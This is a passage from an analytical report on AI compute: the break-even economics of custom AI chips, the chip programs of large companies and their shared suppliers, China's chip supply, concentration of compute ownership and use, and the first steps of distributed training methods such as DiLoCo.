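Speed may be the more valuable gain. Finishing the base-case chip six months earlier would raise s from 0.6 to 0.72 and lower the break-even volume to about 38,000, the same effect as cutting the design cost by nearly a third. AI can do little to shorten the months a factory needs to make the first chips. If a merchant price cut makes sP smaller than c, even a free design would not help.

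### Which buyers clear the threshold

The largest cloud companies easily exceed the break-even volume. Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early February 2026, so a $500 million design would add only about $360 to the cost of each. At 800,000 TPUs a quarter, Google passes the base-case threshold in about a week. Both companies would still exceed break-even at a merchant price of $22,000. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but they span more than one design, and it pays the design cost again for each.

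The leading AI developers would also exceed the break-even volume if they build what they have planned. OpenAI aims to have its custom chips powering 10 gigawatts of compute by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Even at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be five million chips. Anthropic also uses enough compute, but it intends to keep using other companies' chips alongside its own, and only the work it moves to its own design counts toward the break-even volume.

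These companies also consider factors other than cost. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip work, told Axios that the project gives OpenAI "full stack control". Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, argues that companies that want to lead in AI should not depend on another firm's GPU. Tan has a financial interest in persuading them, but the concern is reasonable for a developer whose suppliers also sell AI.

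Companies that need roughly 50,000 to 400,000 chips would gain from a custom chip at Nvidia's current prices but could lose money on it if Nvidia cut those prices. A company with 100,000 custom chips saves only about 19% in the base case, and a year's delay could turn that saving into a loss. Such companies have good reason to wait, or to use the threat of a custom chip to bargain with Nvidia.

Startups, universities and most national research programs fall far below the threshold. A $500 million design spread over 5,000 chips costs $100,000 per chip, nearly three times the price of a merchant GPU. Cheaper design would not soon change this for them, because even if F fell by four-fifths to $100 million, the base case would still require about 11,000 chips of a single design.

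Few of these small buyers could train a frontier model, because training one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer that can afford that many is usually near or above the break-even volume, so the design cost excludes few developers beyond those already excluded by the price of compute. Its larger effect is to give companies with very high volumes a discount that smaller rivals cannot match, and most of that discount is available by the first million chips.

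Small buyers can still use custom chips that someone else paid to design. Thompson and Spanuth expected cloud companies to finance specialized processors and rent them out, combining demand from thousands of small customers to recover the design cost. Google and Amazon now do this, but they also decide how much of the saving to pass on. Because merchant GPUs are so expensive, a cloud company can price its own chips slightly below them and keep most of the saving.

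## Who designs custom AI chips and who manufactures them

Small buyers can use a custom chip only if the company that commissioned it lets them. Five American companies now have their own AI chips, and they differ widely in how many they order and who can use them. Most of the details below come from Tom's Hardware's May 2026 survey.

| Chip | Design partner | Scale | Main use | Outsiders' access |
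|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, MediaTek | About 3.4 million chips in 2026 | Training and running Gemini and customers' models | Google's cloud, and for some customers purchase |
| Amazon Trainium | Marvell | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026 | Training and running models for Anthropic and other cloud customers | Amazon's cloud |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands, across several designs | Inference for Facebook and Instagram | None |
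| Microsoft Maia 200 | Marvell | In use since January 2026 | Running OpenAI's models and Microsoft 365 Copilot | Only through such services |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Broadcom | First deployment due by the end of 2026 | Inference | Oracle plans to install it |

The TPU figure is derived from *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), in which the Taiwanese technology publisher DIGITIMES forecasts that TPU shipments will rise 134% to 8.0 million in 2027. That implies about 3.4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for the third quarter suggests a similar annual total.

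Google first designed TPUs for its own voice recognition and translation. In 2026 it released four systems of the same generation, two in April and two in November (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). One of the April chips is for training and the other for inference, so Google is specializing further within its own program.

Amazon built its Trainium program around one large customer, Anthropic. By October 2025, a single campus in Indiana was running roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for the company. Amazon has since agreed to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

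Meta and Microsoft still buy heavily from Nvidia. Meta uses its own chips for inference but trains its frontier models on Nvidia's, and in February 2026 it agreed to buy "millions" of Nvidia chips. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that Meta will rely mainly on Nvidia and AMD in 2026 and deploy its own chips much faster in 2027. Microsoft says that Maia 200 gives 30% more performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had, but it plans to keep buying from Nvidia and AMD.

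OpenAI has the newest of the five programs and the longest list of other suppliers. According to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI also uses chips from AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that it committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Jalapeño will supplement these chips for years before it could replace them.

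### Programs that failed

Tesla designed the D1 chip, which has 50 billion transistors and 354 processor cores, for its Dojo training computer, but disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025. Elon Musk said "all paths converged to AI6", a later Tesla chip mainly for inference, which Samsung will manufacture under a $16.5 billion contract. Tesla now trains on Nvidia hardware.

Microsoft's first AI chip, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale. Microsoft reportedly designed it more for image processing than for generative AI. Chip researchers made the same wrong guess in 2016, when they concentrated on convolutional networks.

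Microsoft needs far more chips than any break-even volume in the base case, so a shortage of demand cannot explain Maia 100. The buy-or-build formula assumes that the chip does useful work. If a company scraps every second design, each successful design must cover the cost of two, and the base-case break-even volume doubles from 56,000 to about 111,000 chips.

Merchant chips, which are sold to any buyer, can fail in similar ways. Intel cut its 2024 shipment target for its Gaudi 3 AI chip by more than 30% as it struggled with immature software.

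### How large the custom share is

In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a projection that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, their highest share since 2023. In the same projection, custom chip shipments grow by 44.6% and merchant GPU shipments by 16.1%.

DIGITIMES's October 2026 forecast implies a much larger custom share. It projects that 15.3 million of the 26.0 million high-end cloud AI chips shipped in 2027 will be ASICs, outnumbering GPUs for the first time. A second DIGITIMES forecast, *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026), counts servers instead of chips. It projects shipments of 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, with TPU servers making up more than 40% and outnumbering Nvidia's.

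| Source and year | What it counts | Custom share | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, 2026 | AI servers | 27.8% | Not given |
| DIGITIMES, 2026, calculated from its growth rates | High-end cloud AI chips | 46% | 49% |
| DIGITIMES, 2027 | High-end cloud AI chips | 59% | 35% |
| DIGITIMES, 2027 | AI servers | Google alone above 40% | Below Google's |
| Tom's Hardware, May 2026 | "AI chip market", undefined | Not given | About 70% |

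If both DIGITIMES forecasts are right, Google will lead in servers in 2027 while trailing Nvidia in chips. That is possible only if the average Nvidia server holds more chips than the average TPU server, so Google's share looks larger when measured in servers than in chips. This makes the two figures for 2026 hard to reconcile, because the server count gives the lower custom share. The most likely reason is that a count of all AI servers can include machines with cheaper GPUs, which a count of high-end chips leaves out.

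These counts don't measure computing power, since a Trainium3 and a Blackwell GPU with about twice its peak rate each count as one chip. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for this, but Epoch AI warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way, and it is least confident about Trainium. Epoch AI counts chips when they are ready to install, so some are not yet running. It also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

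Nvidia's lead is much larger by revenue, because it charges a higher markup. Broadcom told investors that it could see its AI chip revenue passing $100 billion in 2027. Nvidia's data center business took in more than that in the quarter ending October 2026 alone. The 70% figure would make most sense as a share of revenue.

DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's chip shipments to rise by 18% in 2027 even as its share falls. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Nvidia's dominance was extending from training into inference, the work for which most companies commission custom chips. The predicted swing toward custom chips depends heavily on Google, whose TPUs account for about 57% of the expected increase in ASIC shipments between 2026 and 2027.

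These statistics group chips by type, regardless of who may buy them. A TPU that Google sells to Meta still counts as custom. The custom share could therefore rise while the share of chips that companies keep to themselves falls.

### Who can get the chips

The five custom chip programs give buyers fewer than five options. Most outsiders can use these chips only by renting them through the owner's cloud, on the owner's terms, and Meta does not rent out its MTIA chips at all.

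The TPU is the main exception, and Anthropic was the first large case. In October 2025, Anthropic committed to using up to one million TPUs. Parekh reports that its prospectus lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, Google's design partner, so much of its supply comes from Broadcom as well as from Google. Broadcom is also helping to finance the deal through $42 billion of notes that help pay Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

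Anthropic's access to custom chips comes with long-term commitments to the companies that own them. Whether or not it uses the capacity, it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A developer without Anthropic's revenue and backers could not sign such contracts.

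Meta designs its own chips and is now also a TPU customer. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes TPUs serving AI in production at Meta. SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, previously needed Google's JAX framework to work on TPUs. New versions work directly with PyTorch, which Meta created and many developers use, and code mostly doesn't need rewriting. The difficulty of switching has protected Nvidia, and this change reduces it for small developers as well as for Meta.

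In October 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that it would offer Google's TPUs through its own cloud starting in 2027. It will be the first of Google's cloud rivals to offer them, according to Hale's *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (2026). The Information reported that Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google, and that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. Oracle also intends to install Cerebras chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026).

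The evidence supports a narrower claim than Parekh's conclusion that the TPU is becoming merchant silicon, "sold far and wide". Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, including universities and retailers, but Nvidia's chips are on sale to anyone. The buyers known to be putting large numbers of TPUs in their own or partners' data centers are among the richest companies in AI. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google was still keeping most of its TPUs for itself in July 2026. A small developer may soon be able to rent a TPU from a company other than Google, so it might still get one if Google refused.

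Nvidia is opening its own systems to custom chips. NVLink is its fast connection between the chips in a server rack, and NVLink Fusion extends that connection to chips that other companies design. Amazon's Trainium4, due in late 2026 or early 2027, will support NVLink Fusion, so Amazon could combine Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs in one cluster.

Such semi-custom systems could lower the cost of entering chip design, since a company would no longer have to develop its own high-speed links. The company would, however, depend on Nvidia for the links that let many chips work as one, and Nvidia would still earn money from racks whose main processors it did not make.

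### Many designs, one set of factories

The companies that design AI chips rely on a small group of suppliers, and each later stage of production has fewer companies than the design stage.

Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom and Marvell together control roughly 95% of the market for this kind of co-design. Broadcom has confirmed six major customers for custom AI chips, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, ByteDance and Fujitsu. Several companies trying to rely less on Nvidia therefore now rely on Broadcom.

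TSMC manufactures the chips for all five American programs and for Nvidia. The main exception is Samsung's contract to make Tesla's AI6. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main parts of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies, with chip manufacturing the clearest case. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and running it well takes expertise that competitors struggle to copy.

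After fabrication, the processor and its memory have to go into one module. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a shared base layer. TSMC planned to raise CoWoS capacity from 65,000–75,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 120,000–130,000 in 2026. Nvidia secured roughly 60% of the 2026 allocation, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%, leaving about 14% for everyone else.

Until TSMC adds more packaging lines, a new chip design can get capacity only if another design gets less. Broadcom's 15% has to serve Google, Meta and OpenAI, so Jalapeño probably competes with TPUs for some of the same capacity. Competition was especially strong in the second half of 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin, AMD's Helios, Trainium3 and the latest TPU all entered mass production, according to *New GPU and ASIC platforms to drive stronger server shipments in 2H26* (Lee, 2026).

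The same three companies make the memory, whichever chip it goes into. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Trainium3 and Maia 200 have very different processors, but all use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM3E, in amounts from 144 to 216 gigabytes. Designing its own chip does little to protect a company from memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Those figures cover all the memory and storage these companies buy, not just high-bandwidth memory.

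The main bottleneck in chip production changes over time. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that packaging limited production more than wafer fabrication did. By October, DIGITIMES reported that the shortage was shifting to high-bandwidth memory, circuit boards, and the substrates and special glass fabric underneath the chips. Custom and merchant chips both need all of these, so a company cannot avoid the shortage by designing its own processor.

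The chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It has begun delivering a more precise version called High-NA. Ten of these machines were reportedly running at four customers by September 2026, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM* (2026).

Each new chip designer therefore adds orders to the same factories. If AI tools made chip design much cheaper, more companies would have designs ready to manufacture, but the industry could not make more advanced chips until its suppliers expanded. In a shortage, suppliers tend to favor customers who can pay early and order in bulk, which gives the largest companies an advantage beyond being able to afford the design cost.

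### The projection of a single manufacturer

Thompson and Spanuth projected in 2018 that the industry would be able to support only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They extrapolated from the cost of a new factory and from chip sales, which were rising more slowly. They treated the result mainly as a sign that those trends could not continue.

TSMC already makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips outside China, which is close to that projection. Other companies are still investing in chip manufacturing as a whole. Samsung has the Tesla contract, and four customers are running ASML's newest machines, although some of those customers may be memory makers.

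The cause also differs from the one Thompson and Spanuth expected, which was too little revenue for a rival to survive. Demand for AI chips has kept sales growing. TSMC forecasts that its AI chip revenue will grow 60% a year through 2029, and it planned up to $56 billion of capital spending for 2026. A market growing that fast can probably support a second manufacturer. TSMC's position rests on customers preferring it, so a rival that matched its quality could take some of its orders.

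### China's separate chain

Chinese companies have a different reason to design chips. American export rules restrict their access to the best merchant chips, so they often can't buy anything comparable. A domestic chip can therefore be worth making even if it is slower and more expensive than Nvidia's. Before the restrictions tightened, Nvidia sold weaker chips designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that these made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while it could legally export them.

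Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend 910C on a 7-nanometer process because export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. Tom's Hardware reported a target of 600,000 of these chips for 2026, but a yield (the share of chips that work) of only around 20%. Another designer, Cambricon, planned to triple its output to 500,000 chips.

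These volumes are small next to the American programs. The 910C performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly 80% of the H100's rate, so 600,000 of them would equal about 490,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped nearly four times that capacity in TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, runs part of its live service on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is weaker evidence of independence than training a frontier model on them would be, because training needs many more chips to work together without failures.

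Capital spending by the large Chinese cloud companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu will also rise, by more than 80% in 2026, according to TrendForce estimates reported by Evertiq. The four account for only a little over a tenth of spending by the world's nine largest cloud companies. ByteDance is increasing its spending the most, partly to develop its own chips.

China's supply chain is still not fully separate from America's, because ByteDance relies on Broadcom, an American company, for part of its custom chip design. The fully domestic route relies on SMIC for manufacturing, so Chinese AI computing depends on a single foundry about as much as American AI computing depends on TSMC.

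## How concentrated AI compute is now

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies, called hyperscalers, have the largest data centers. All except Meta rent out part of their capacity, so their customers decide how some of that compute is used.

### Who owns the chips

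Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have supplied, mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among owners, assigning TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because many companies buy them.

Epoch AI estimates hyperscalers' Nvidia purchases from what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers. In the quarter to January 2026, the five hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the five using financial analysts' estimates, and checks the results against each company's capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would mean that Nvidia received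 a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, which is implausible when Meta was rapidly spending more on AI. It puts Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7–8%. Hyperscalers also pay an estimated 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud companies, so they get 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average buyer.

The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. The row for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the 71% minus Google's and Meta's shares.

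| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | TPUs (almost 4 million) |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | About 6.9 million | 34.5% | Mostly Nvidia GPUs, plus Amazon's Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% | Mostly Nvidia GPUs |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | Nvidia GPUs |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | Nvidia GPUs |
| Chinese companies together | Just over 1 million | Just over 5% | Huawei and Nvidia |
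| Everyone else | About 3.3 million | About 17% | Mostly Nvidia GPUs |

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Dozens of smaller neoclouds probably own much of the compute in the last row. Some of them build for foreign governments' AI programs, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" and which brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025.

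The 71% figure for the hyperscalers' share is imprecise. An earlier Epoch AI post put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both estimates show the share rising. They omit Microsoft's and Meta's own chips and those of startups such as Cerebras, though Epoch AI thinks the five chip designers it tracks supply the vast majority of AI compute.

Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership figures because the data were not final. Later sales suggest that Google's compute has kept growing quickly. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped TPU capacity in the third quarter of 2026 equal to about half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

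The ownership of custom AI chips is becoming harder to determine. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing for Anthropic and OpenAI, and it closed a first tranche of $35 billion in June for a one-gigawatt Anthropic deployment, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Epoch AI's rule of counting every TPU as Google's worked while Google kept them all, but it would now overstate Google's share. Some other holdings are already shared, such as xAI's Colossus 2 data center, which outside investors partly own but Epoch AI counts entirely as xAI's.

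### A concentration index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It is 10,000 if one company owns everything and approaches zero if many tiny companies share ownership. Squaring gives the largest companies extra weight.

In the table, Google contributes 25² = 625 and Meta 11.5² = 132. CoreWeave and xAI add 18 and 8. The index also needs separate shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, but the possible range is fairly narrow:

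- If the three have equal shares of 11.5%, they add 397, the lowest possible amount. If everyone else is also very small, the index is about 1,180.
- Google is the largest owner, and Epoch AI ranks each top hyperscaler above China's 5%. The most unequal split is therefore about 24.5%, 5% and 5%, which adds 650. The remaining owners, including those in China, could add up to 94 if each were as large as CoreWeave, the likely sixth-largest owner. The index is then about 1,530.

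Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as it would be with six to nine companies of equal size. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as moderately concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800.

"Moderately concentrated" is misleading for frontier AI because the index covers only chip ownership, one stage of the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic add almost nothing to the index because they own almost none of the chips they use. An index of chip manufacturing would be far higher because TSMC dominates that stage. The index also treats Google, Amazon and Microsoft as independent of one another, although all three have large contracts with Anthropic.

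Antitrust agencies use the index to judge whether companies can raise prices, not whether a company can train a dangerous model. A company with 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that a million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, so a company with 200,000 could run several. GPT-4 is far from the frontier now, but as the world's compute grows, the number of companies that can reach any fixed level of capability can increase even if the index stays the same.

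### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, one estimate of how many were running at the time.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
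| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data center capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI acquired Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. Epoch AI also made a separate estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which is very close to the main figure.

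The Anthropic estimate depends on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Trainium2 chips, which supply roughly 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the rest powered Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, which supply nearly 980. The average of about 860 per megawatt gives a total of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its estimated power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain this gap, or OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

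The main uncertainty for Google and Meta is how they divide their chips internally, which is why DeepMind's interval runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million even though Google is the largest owner.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 31% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Some of the compute sold was not yet running, because chips can take months to install and Nvidia records a sale when it delivers them to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if the delay averaged one quarter, which would make the five developers' share 38%, and about 12 million if it averaged two, which would make it 51%. In May 2026, before it published the newer estimates, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half of the total. That is still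 the more likely answer, but an average delay of two quarters would put them at about half.

The five could use so little of the world's AI compute, despite having access to the largest fleets, because their parent companies and suppliers have many other uses for the chips:

- Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's Gemini models.
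- Google and Meta use AI to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. Outside estimates in mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's AI compute went to such systems.
- Smaller developers train their own models, and cloud companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download.
- Some of the remaining compute is for image and video generation, biology and robotics.

The five developers' combined share would be up to about 5 percentage points higher if it included the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers.

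Use is becoming concentrated quickly. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 386,000 and 209,000 H100-equivalents. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so it was probably about 6.7 million at the start of the year. The two companies' combined share of all chips sold therefore rose from about 9% to about 15% in one year. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Higher prices could explain some of this increase, but it is so large that Anthropic almost certainly uses far more compute than it did at the end of 2025.

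### How large the largest sites are

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 near Memphis had about 946 megawatts, and the site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, had about 824. Each could draw more power than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

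Colossus 2 is probably the largest AI data center by computing power, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its newer Nvidia chips do more calculations per watt than the Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

The largest AI computing site changes often. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held the record for capacity at some point. According to Epoch AI, that record has doubled about every seven months since 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is about the same pace, so the largest site's share of the total has stayed roughly constant. At the end of 2025 the largest site was New Carlisle, whose 470,000 H100-equivalents were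 about 3% of the compute then running.

Google owns the most AI compute, but it does not own the largest data centers. Epoch AI lists eleven Google sites with AI chips running at the end of 2025. The largest, in New Albany, Ohio, had only about 210,000 H100-equivalents, and none of Google's chips were in the world's three largest data centers. Together, the eleven sites held less than a quarter of the compute Google was probably running, so Epoch AI's list misses most of Google's capacity.

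Data on AI computing sites has gaps because of how researchers find the sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 dataset, relied on public reports to catalog more than 500 AI computing systems from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI now also uses satellite images and building permits, which reveal sites that companies have not described in detail. But it focuses on data centers that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually need about 100 megawatts or more, so it could miss a lot of compute at smaller sites.

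### China's share

Chinese companies together held just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any leading American hyperscaler, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI. Much of their supply now comes from Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers in mainland China illegally obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025. Its 5% figure for China's share excludes these chips, and counting them would raise the share to between about 7% and 13%. The smuggled compute might exceed the roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia has sold to China legally since 2022.

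Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which is not counted in what they own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly as much as all Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how far China's large sites lag behind America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the buildings with enough rooftop cooling for AI chips, and estimated their power capacity from the size and number of the cooling units. Blurred fan blades and water vapor showed which buildings were running. Together with Huawei's chip sales, this evidence suggests that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were in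 use, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

The Horinger site in China has about 18% of Colossus 2's power but, by the central estimate, about 7% of its computing capacity. Its running buildings have 170 megawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The site gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but the inefficiency of Huawei's chips cancels out much of that advantage.

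Horinger may not be China's largest AI site. Cottier and Bye think a Huawei site in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab run by the data center company VNET could match or slightly exceed it. Another Epoch AI dataset lists Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, which would still be only about 12% of Colossus 2's total.

### What custom chips contribute to concentration

Google owes its lead to its own chips, called TPUs. Without them it would have had only about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half as many as Meta. But the other four hyperscalers together owned far more compute than Google, and they got most of it from Nvidia. Microsoft and Meta have become two of the largest owners while relying almost entirely on merchant chips.

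Nvidia sells its chips on the open market, so their ownership is a clearer test of whether compute would be concentrated without in-house chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60% of all Nvidia AI compute, compared with 71% of compute across all AI chips. In-house chips add roughly 11 percentage points to the hyperscalers' share, but these five companies would own most of the total even without them. They can afford both to buy merchant chips and to design their own, so restricting them to merchant chips would probably not have dispersed ownership much.

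Merchant chips have nevertheless let new companies become large owners of AI compute. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, many of them not designed for AI data centers, and about 520,000 at the end of 2025. xAI opened its first large data center in 2024 and had 550,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Both companies needed billions of dollars but did not have to design a chip first.

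Custom chips may become more important to concentration as the hyperscalers spend a smaller share of their budgets on Nvidia. Chen (2026) reports in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia received 26.8 cents of each dollar, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. In-house chips could explain some of this drop, but so could higher spending on buildings and memory.

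If hyperscalers replace GPUs with their own chips, smaller buyers could get more of Nvidia's GPUs. Customers other than the hyperscalers led Nvidia's sales growth in the quarter to January 2026, which is consistent with this. This shift would make ownership of merchant chips less concentrated, but it would not necessarily reduce the hyperscalers' share of all AI compute, because that share includes their own chips.

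Because the H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic, it may also understate the advantage of companies with the newest chips. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore serve very different numbers of users, and the one that bought its chips more recently can usually serve more.

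## What could spread capable AI across many machines

Large companies own most AI compute, but capable AI could still spread to many machines. Developers could split training among many sites, and better methods could reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Companies could publish their models' parameters, and the chips in phones and PCs could become good enough to run them. Of these, only distributed training could move the training of frontier models out of large clusters. The others mostly spread capabilities that a large cluster reached first.

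### How separate sites can train one model

In standard training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes different data and computes a gradient, a list of small changes, one per parameter, that would reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. Fast links inside a data center make this exchange quick, but home internet connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters whose training took about 235,000 steps. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

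DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site m compares its new parameters, θ_m, with the starting point and sends the difference.
4. The system averages the differences across all M sites: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θ_m).
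5. It treats Δ as one large gradient, uses it to update θ, and sends the result to every site.

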